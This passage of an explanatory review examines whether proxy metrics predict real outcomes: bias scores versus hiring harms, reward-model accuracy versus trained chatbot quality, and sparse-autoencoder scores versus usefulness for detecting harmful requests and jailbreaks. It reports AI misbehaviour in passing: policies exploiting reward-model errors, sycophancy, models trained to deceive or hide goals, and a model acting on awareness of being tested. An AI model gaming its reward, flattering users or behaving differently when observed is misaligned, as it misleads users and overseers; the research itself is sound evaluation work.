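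Even a test in which a model scores applicants directly can miss an allocation harm, which occurs when a group unfairly loses a resource or opportunity such as a job. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) had ten models score résumés for four jobs and grade essays by native and non-native writers of English. They then simulated selecting only the highest-scoring candidates. A common bias metric, the difference between two groups' average scores, correlated with the gap in selection rates at 0.89 for essays but only 0.13 for résumés. Two metrics that compare the groups' full distributions of scores did no better on résumés, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.09.

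Averages can mislead. For example, four applicants from group A might score 80, 80, 80 and 20, while four from group B all score 65. Both groups average 65, so the metric shows no bias. But if one applicant is drawn at random from each group and the higher scorer gets the job, group A wins three times in four. The résumé scores in the study were similarly lopsided, with more extreme values than the essay scores, and Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference between the tasks.

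They recommend the rank-biserial correlation instead. Across all pairs made up of one candidate from each group, it is the share in which A scores higher minus the share in which B does. In the example, that is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. In both tasks, its correlation with the gap in selection rates was at least 0.86. This is partly because the metric is so close to the outcome. With two candidates and one job, as in the example, the metric equals the gap in selection rates.

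### How the format of an audit affects its verdict

Auditors can also ask a model for the decision itself, but the result may depend on how they ask. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave models appeals for charitable aid. The models favoured applicants with minority names when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when ranking appeals side by side.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including a small rerun of the aid appeals. They used names to signal race and gender, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants.

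Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, applicants with Black names had an advantage of 0.047 rating points, about half of what Lukk found for aid, and faced no detectable penalty in the rankings. The data rule out a ranking penalty of the size Lukk reported for hiring, but not for lending or triage. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied ranks, which the original audit did not, so part of Lukk's result may come from forcing models to break ties. Format may still matter elsewhere. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes a hiring disparity that was not apparent when models judged résumés individually.

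Whether the applications differed in quality had a clearer effect on the audit's results. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. Asked what these requests were for, the models described 89 per cent of them as tests of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, that share fell to 2 per cent and the ties disappeared. An auditor who used only otherwise identical applications would have reported perfect equality without learning how the models rank applicants of different quality.

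Being listed first also improved rank by 0.11 places, nearly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

### Whether narrower tests predict better

Each indicator that failed left out something that affects the outcome. WEAT leaves out the task. A hate-speech detector uses all the words in a tweet, and its mistakes also depend on the tweets it was trained on. The "nurse is" test leaves out the length of the output. A model writing a story makes many more choices that can affect whether the hero is a girl or a boy. A difference in average scores leaves out the decision, which benefits only the applicants at the top of the list.

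Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) cites the correspondence principle, which holds that a measure predicts best when it is as general or as specific as its target. In one experiment, people's attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted their responses to a case of workplace hair discrimination better than their general attitudes to Black people did. If the principle holds for AI models, some of the weak correlations may reflect badly matched tests, and better matching could strengthen them.

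Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, tried this with WEAT. One of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' word lists compares mathematics with the arts, but the pronoun task is about jobs. Katô and Miyao took the job words from the pronoun task itself and made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias. The rank correlation between WEAT and bias in the task was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. But they also used the job words to alter the embeddings, so some of the improvement may come from changing the right words rather than from measuring them.

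Matching did not help with hate speech, where the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with words drawn from the tweets. Katô and Miyao suspect this is because of context, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

A well-matched score can also stop predicting bias when the data change. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic metric that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both were measured on the same dataset. The metric explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in that bias when it was measured on a different dataset. Results can be steadier within a single use. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes hiring experiments in which differences of a few percentage points persisted when researchers changed the prompts or removed interview transcripts.

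Katô and Miyao still advise against replacing the pronoun test with their improved score. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the system performed better on stereotypical sentences than on the others, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improved score ranked the embeddings well, but a score of 0 did not mean that the application was unbiased.

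## Reward-model accuracy and the models trained on it

A reward model is trained to score answers as people would, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to whichever of two answers people prefer. Researchers have been able to test by experiment whether accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting chatbot, because they can train one and observe the outcome.

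### How training from human feedback works

Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the answer they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model r, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual method assumes that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

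and adjusts the reward model until this formula makes the choices in the data as probable as possible. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time.

Next, a second model, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves far from its starting point. Since no person reads the answers at this stage, the policy can learn the reward model's mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

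Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without training a policy. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of answer pairs, kept out of training, in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Guessing gives 50 per cent. To measure it, a developer needs only a stored set of pairs. The alternative is to train a new language model with each candidate reward model and then test the results, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call prohibitively expensive. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

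### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's reward-model score keeps rising after the true quality of its answers has begun to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying people for huge numbers of judgements. They treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they selected or trained harder against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed

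gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model normally writes. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and then tested it up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The formula predicted the level of the gain well at these larger values, which had played no part in choosing it.

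Accuracy alone does not show when the fall will begin. Suppose a language model can give ten answers to a prompt, with true qualities from 1 to 10, which form 45 pairs. One reward model ranks the best three answers correctly but reverses the order of answers 5 to 7 and of answers 1 to 4, so it gets nine pairs wrong. Another ranks everything correctly except the worst answer, which it puts first because of an elaborate apology. It also gets nine pairs wrong, so both models are 80 per cent accurate. If each model is used to choose the answer it ranks highest from a random selection of the ten, the average true quality of the chosen answer is as follows.

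| Answers to choose from | Errors only among weaker answers | Worst answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Using the reward model that favours apologies to choose between two answers is better than taking one at random, but using it to choose among five is worse. A policy trained hard on its scores would learn to apologise.

### Experiments with a known true reward

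To find out how much such differences matter in practice, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it. This made 90 pairs. For every pair, the team optimised one policy for the copy and another for the truth, using the same settings, and calculated

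share of gain kept = (true score using the copy − starting score) / (true score using the truth − starting score)

Suppose a model starts with a score of 2, and training raises it to 6 with the true reward but only to 5 with the reward model. The reward model then achieves 0.75 of the possible improvement, and a quarter is lost. Wen and colleagues call the 0.75 the normalised drop ratio.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, but copies with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues also scored how the policy from the most accurate copy ranked, where 1 means it always came first and 0.5 is the score for always coming second. It scored 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

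As in the example above, it mattered where the reward model made its errors. Accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one. For best-of-N, which shifts the answers less, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Using test prompts from the same subject as the results being predicted did not always help. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

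All 90 pairs come from the same ten reward models, so these figures are less precise than they would be with 90 independent pairs. Another experiment with those reward models gave 0.48 for PPO without a penalty, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment.

Gao and colleagues earlier found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss, a measure of error that also reflects the confidence of predictions, are equally robust to optimisation. They varied the size of the reward models and the amount of data, whereas Wen and colleagues varied the number of wrong labels. Reward models that differ only in size may well err on similar inputs, which would make a single measure of error a better guide to their robustness.

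Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, because the training algorithm then has little signal to learn from. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

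Razin and colleagues then trained a small language model with six reward models, one of them built to be perfectly accurate but with low reward variance. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the specially built reward model, and accuracy matters more in longer training, when a policy has time to exploit errors. The best reward model also sometimes differed between language models, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

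### Predicting people's votes

All three of those studies used another reward model in place of human judges, but Frick and colleagues used people. They trained the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of nine popular reward models. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that each reward model scored highest became the example to imitate, and another of the 16 became the example to avoid. The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of scoring new answers during training. They then put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

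Frick and colleagues compared the results with 12 metrics across 12 domains. Some metrics tested a reward model's agreement with earlier human votes, in categories such as mathematics and hard prompts. The others tested whether it could tell right answers from wrong ones on questions with checkable answers. The team published both sets of tests as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. Its correlation with the policies' scores on Chatbot Arena was 0.77, rising to 0.80 when the team gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.60 for average accuracy on the checkable questions. Another metric measured how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 existing chatbots matched people's ranking, and its correlation with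 the policies' scores was close to zero. Frick and colleagues suggest that this metric is too coarse, since a reward model can rank chatbots correctly and still misjudge many individual answers.

Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the votes. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which makes the correlation less informative, as with the ImageNet models above 70 per cent.

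With nine reward models, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also identified the best metric using the same nine cases, so 0.77 is probably somewhat too high. The policies had fairly similar Arena scores. The best scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the language model before this training, so it would win about 55 per cent of votes against that model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with by far the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

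### RewardBench 2 and the origin of the reward model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to be harder than the original RewardBench and to predict results better. It has about 1,900 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. Most of the prompts come from real conversations and had not appeared in other tests. Except on questions with several correct answers, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

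The benchmark predicted the results of best-of-N selection well. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven existing tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results across the tests. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice mattered less. The correlation may be lower for the strong models developers now use.

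They also used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Each policy started as Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The results below are for five of the reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy, high score | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same origin, middling score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
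| Same origin, very low score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different origin | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Same origin, trained on different prompts | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score gave the best results in best-of-N selection but hardly improved the policy under PPO. It was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different post-training. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Among reward models that matched the policy in both starting model and training prompts, a rise in benchmark score from about 50 to 68 made almost no difference to PPO results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and data instead of downloading the reward model.

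Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72. Excluding the three lowest-scoring models, two of which were close to useless, the correlation is about −0.72. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to identify a very bad reward model, but choosing among the rest by benchmark score would have been misleading. Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each policy found during training, so the PPO results leave out any later decline from over-optimisation.

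The same 17 reward models provide a new test of Frick and colleagues' preferred measure, accuracy on the human votes in PPE. Its correlation with the PPO results is about 0.89 across all 17 models, but about −0.29 without the same three worst ones. This comparison differs from the original experiment because the outcome was a set of tests instead of human votes, and the training method was PPO instead of DPO. Still, it doesn't support using the measure to choose among good reward models of mixed origin.

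### Finding a better indicator

A developer cannot afford a full training run for every candidate reward model, but a research team can afford ten or twenty and check which cheaper measure would have predicted the results. Comparisons cost even less when a gold reward model makes them instead of people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to supply up to 300,000 comparisons. Researchers can test few other safety indicators against outcomes this often without waiting for someone to be harmed. This repeated testing makes it practical to replace a poor indicator with a better one.

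Wen and colleagues tried five answers per prompt instead of two, which raised accuracy's rank correlation with PPO results only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. A larger improvement came from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The study trained the same policy with two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved on outside tests when trained with Qwen3-14B, while its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

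The reward models differed more in their reasons than in their choices. On one benchmark, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but give the reply's bullet points as the reason. Lai and colleagues therefore counted a choice as correct only if the reasons were also sound. Across their reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained policies' results at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

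Much of that gap seems to come from the single collapse. For the six other reward models, the published results give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better, and a collapse is the failure a developer would most want to foresee. But Lai and colleagues trained two of the six models specifically to do well on the stricter score, so it needs to be tested on reward models from other teams.

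Tests also predict results better in some cases when they more closely match how the model will be used, as with bias scores. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models and the policies trained on them. A general multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the policies' performance, while a benchmark about cultural knowledge and values accounted for more than 60 per cent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a test of individual users' preferences predicted best-of-N and PPO results better than existing benchmarks.

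Human preference is itself a stand-in for whether an answer is true, safe or useful. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that users tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models pick up this tendency. People may also reward flattery. This concern became prominent in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Chatbot Arena votes for the style of the answers, the correlations with their human-preference tests fell slightly, while those with the checkable questions stayed the same. A reward model could therefore predict votes perfectly and still train a policy to give pleasing answers that are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the finished policy with separate safety tests as well as new human judgements.

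## Reconstruction and sparsity scores in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study an AI model's internal activity to work out how it reaches its answers. They cannot check their tools as directly as others have checked reward models, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. From late 2023, many of them ranked versions of one popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, by two scores that need no such list, reconstruction and sparsity. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether the tool had become more useful as its scores improved.

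### How a sparse autoencoder works

While a language model processes a word, its internal state at each stage is a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation vector. A single number rarely stands for a single concept. The usual explanation is that the model gives each concept its own direction and adds up the directions of the few concepts that apply, which lets it represent many more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that is trained to split the vector back into those separate directions.

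In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set it out in *SAEBench*, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list h, and a decoder rebuilds x from h:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise

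loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its copy. The second term, which penalises active features, is the sum of all the features' strengths multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy less accurate.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. An autoencoder with one feature along each axis can copy x perfectly by using the features at strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. An autoencoder with a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can copy x perfectly with that feature alone at strength 5, for a loss of 0.5. If inputs often combine the two axes in this ratio, training will favour the single feature, which researchers hope corresponds to a real concept.

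The sparsity score, L0, is the average number of active features per activation vector. For reconstruction, researchers use either explained variance, the share of the variation in x that the copy reproduces, or the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H is the language model's error in predicting the next word. H_orig is the error with the original activations, H* is the error with the autoencoder's copies in their place, and H₀ is the error with zeros in their place. If these errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the loss recovered is 0.95. A new design counted as an improvement if it reconstructed activations better than other designs with the same number of active features.

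Researchers expected better scores to mean features closer to the model's own concepts. They could then detect something in a model, such as a user's harmful intent, by monitoring the right feature, or change the model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations (steering). Karvonen and colleagues point out that good scores don't guarantee any of this. An autoencoder of unlimited size could keep a separate feature for every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active feature, but its features would explain nothing about the model.

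### Comparing the old scores with more practical measures

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One is automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature from examples and predicts which other passages will activate it. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few features can pick out texts with a known attribute, such as their language. RAVEL tests whether changing features can edit one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language spoken there. Another measure tests for feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S activates on most such words but not on some, because more specific features activate instead.

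Gains on the old scores did not reliably bring gains on these measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of generality. At the same sparsity, it reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs, TopK and BatchTopK, but it came first on five of the eight measures in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. The old scores did identify the weakest design, the original ReLU autoencoder. It had the lowest loss recovered, and every other design also beat it on four of the more practical measures.

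The scores could also mislead about the direction of change. When the team increased the number of available features from about 4,000 to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved in every design. But absorption got worse in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka.

### Detecting concepts in difficult conditions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. It compared classifiers trained on 16 or 128 autoencoder features with five standard methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual way to build an activation probe.

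The researchers expected the autoencoders to help most when the training data were poor, since a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be harder to mislead. So they set up four difficult conditions: as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels on up to half the examples, and test data that differed from the training data, for example in language.

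For scarce and unbalanced data, the team simulated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. Adding autoencoders to the practitioner's options did not improve results on average. For wrong labels and changed data, where a validation set would be misleading, the team compared an autoencoder classifier with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average.

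One feature shows how this could happen. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the feature's AUC was 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. The feature was easy to interpret but narrower than the concept the researchers wanted.

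Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at detection in ordinary conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. With only eight designs, the comparison could have missed a modest real improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction loss may not be a good proxy for the tasks people care about.

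They also describe how easily a weak comparison can make autoencoders look useful. Their classifiers beat the standard methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets when they used autoencoder features from only the last word, and on 19.6 per cent when they used features from every word. When the standard methods could also use every word, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

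Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's test, in which classifiers had to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot. The test data included jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that the classifiers had not been trained on. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

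An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. The best single autoencoder feature did much worse. A classifier that combined about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar data than one trained on the originals. This suggests the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent. A reconstruction score averages over everything in the activations, so it can be high even when the autoencoder has lost the information a safety researcher needs.

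Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had found similar problems with detection, steering and removing dangerous knowledge, and clear successes were rare. The team gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority and turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It did not abandon the tool, and later in 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection of autoencoders.

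Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says the team made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress with reconstruction and sparsity instead of performance on concrete tasks. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how useful a smaller error was.

### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they chose, so that they had a known list of concepts to check against. Each activation vector had 100 numbers and combined an average of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. The researchers gave the autoencoders advantages, including the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and counted how many of the true directions the autoencoders recovered.

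In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Explained variance therefore gave no reason to prefer TopK.

The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. In this set-up, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can get much of its score from them. Missing rare features would be a serious weakness in a safety tool if the concepts that matter most for safety are rare.

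When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so low recovery is not inevitable. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 under the same conditions, yet still explained roughly two-thirds of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which fixes the number of active features for every activation vector. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike the concepts in real text, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

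The team compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. In one restricted version, each feature's direction started at random and could turn by at most about 37 degrees during training. The restricted versions scored close to the ordinary ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing facts in RAVEL.

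Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But their results don't show that random features do as well as learned ones. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of this model's activation vectors, are almost at right angles, so a turn of 37 degrees leaves considerable room for learning. When the team fixed the directions completely, explained variance for one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another design's RAVEL score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. Sparse probing scores hardly changed, so they are the weakest evidence of learning among these tests.

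### Interpretability and steering

Automated interpretability scores were an obvious replacement once researchers doubted the reconstruction score, since people want features they can understand. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores predict how well features steer a model. They trained 90 autoencoders of five designs on three language models. To measure steering, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the request and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

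The study measured agreement between interpretability and steering scores with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs of autoencoders that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.298, so the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair was also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time. Agreement was strongest among autoencoders with about 50 active features, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among those with more than 500.

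Many features have little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues then selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This more than doubled the average steering score for each language model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B. The agreement between steering and interpretability fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. However, the steering scores were for the selected features, while the interpretability scores were for the whole autoencoder. The result shows that the overall interpretability score is little help in choosing an autoencoder for steering, but not whether the more interpretable of the selected features also steer better.

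### The audit of SAEBench

SAEBench was meant to correct the field's reliance on reconstruction and sparsity scores, but its own measures were also proxies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its measures, including a sparse-probing test added after publication, and found that two failed.

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the tester switches off the features most closely linked to gender.
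- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features most closely linked to one category, such as a profession. It measures whether this damages the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for others.

Chanin first scored the same autoencoders repeatedly during training. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. He then trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and compared three of the measures with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. He could not test automated interpretability this way because it needs real text, or RAVEL because it needs a real language model. The rank correlations are below, with the number of features used or switched off in brackets.

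| Measure | Few features | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 (1) | 0.76 (4) | 0.49 (16) |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 (10) | 0.46 (100) | 0.60 (500) |

The standard setting for both failed measures is ten features. At that setting, targeted probe perturbation had no relationship with true quality. Spurious correlation removal gave an autoencoder built from the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, even though the measure looks acceptable in the table. Its correlation with true quality also varied from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin made reasonable changes to the artificial data.

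The most reliable of the audited measures was the newer sparse-probing test, which uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of the original five. But it separated similar autoencoders poorly, and developers usually need to compare a design with a slightly altered version. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each. On many of the measures, including some settings of the newer test, a different variant scored best in each round of training.

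Reconstruction error separated autoencoders more clearly and consistently than any of the other measures. Researchers could measure it precisely enough to detect small improvements, which may help explain its appeal, but its connection to usefulness was uncertain.

The audit also weakens part of the original case against the old scores. Matryoshka came first on five measures, including the two that failed. And a very noisy new measure will disagree with an old one even if the old one is a good indicator. The conclusion that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make autoencoders more useful therefore depends more on Kantamneni and colleagues' detection tests and on the experiments with known features.

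### The case for sparse autoencoders

Sam Marks of Anthropic, another contributor to SAEBench, objected to Google DeepMind's reading of its results. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not beat an ordinary probe at detecting harmful intent. A probe learns from labelled examples of what the researcher wants to find, while an autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. Harmful intent, as people define it, may not be one of the model's concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a small gap would not have worried him, but that a large one suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. He thought a tool that people defend on practical grounds should be useful for tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

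They agreed more about discovery, where researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. Google DeepMind credits autoencoders with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they plan ahead without being asked to. Autoencoders also helped researchers extract a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model, a task that resembles real safety work. But Marks, who worked on that audit, says that searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so autoencoders were useful there but not clearly necessary.

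Autoencoders have also helped researchers find faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed from autoencoder features that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. On sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, this single feature was much more accurate than logistic regression trained on the dataset's labels. Logistic regression could also reveal the labelling problem, but the autoencoder made it easier to notice.

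The evidence on steering is mixed. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that earlier tests may have underestimated autoencoders by using badly chosen features. But they mainly compared ways of choosing features, and simpler methods have also done well. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from acting on its awareness that it was being tested, the best method used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

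Neither reconstruction nor sparsity measures how much an autoencoder helps people make discoveries. Kantamneni and Engels suggest that a benchmark requiring a lot of interpretability work in a short time might show an advantage for autoencoders. For example, one team could use autoencoders to search models for planted faults while another team searched without them, and researchers could compare how often and how quickly each team found the faults.

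## Probe accuracy and detection in realistic conditions

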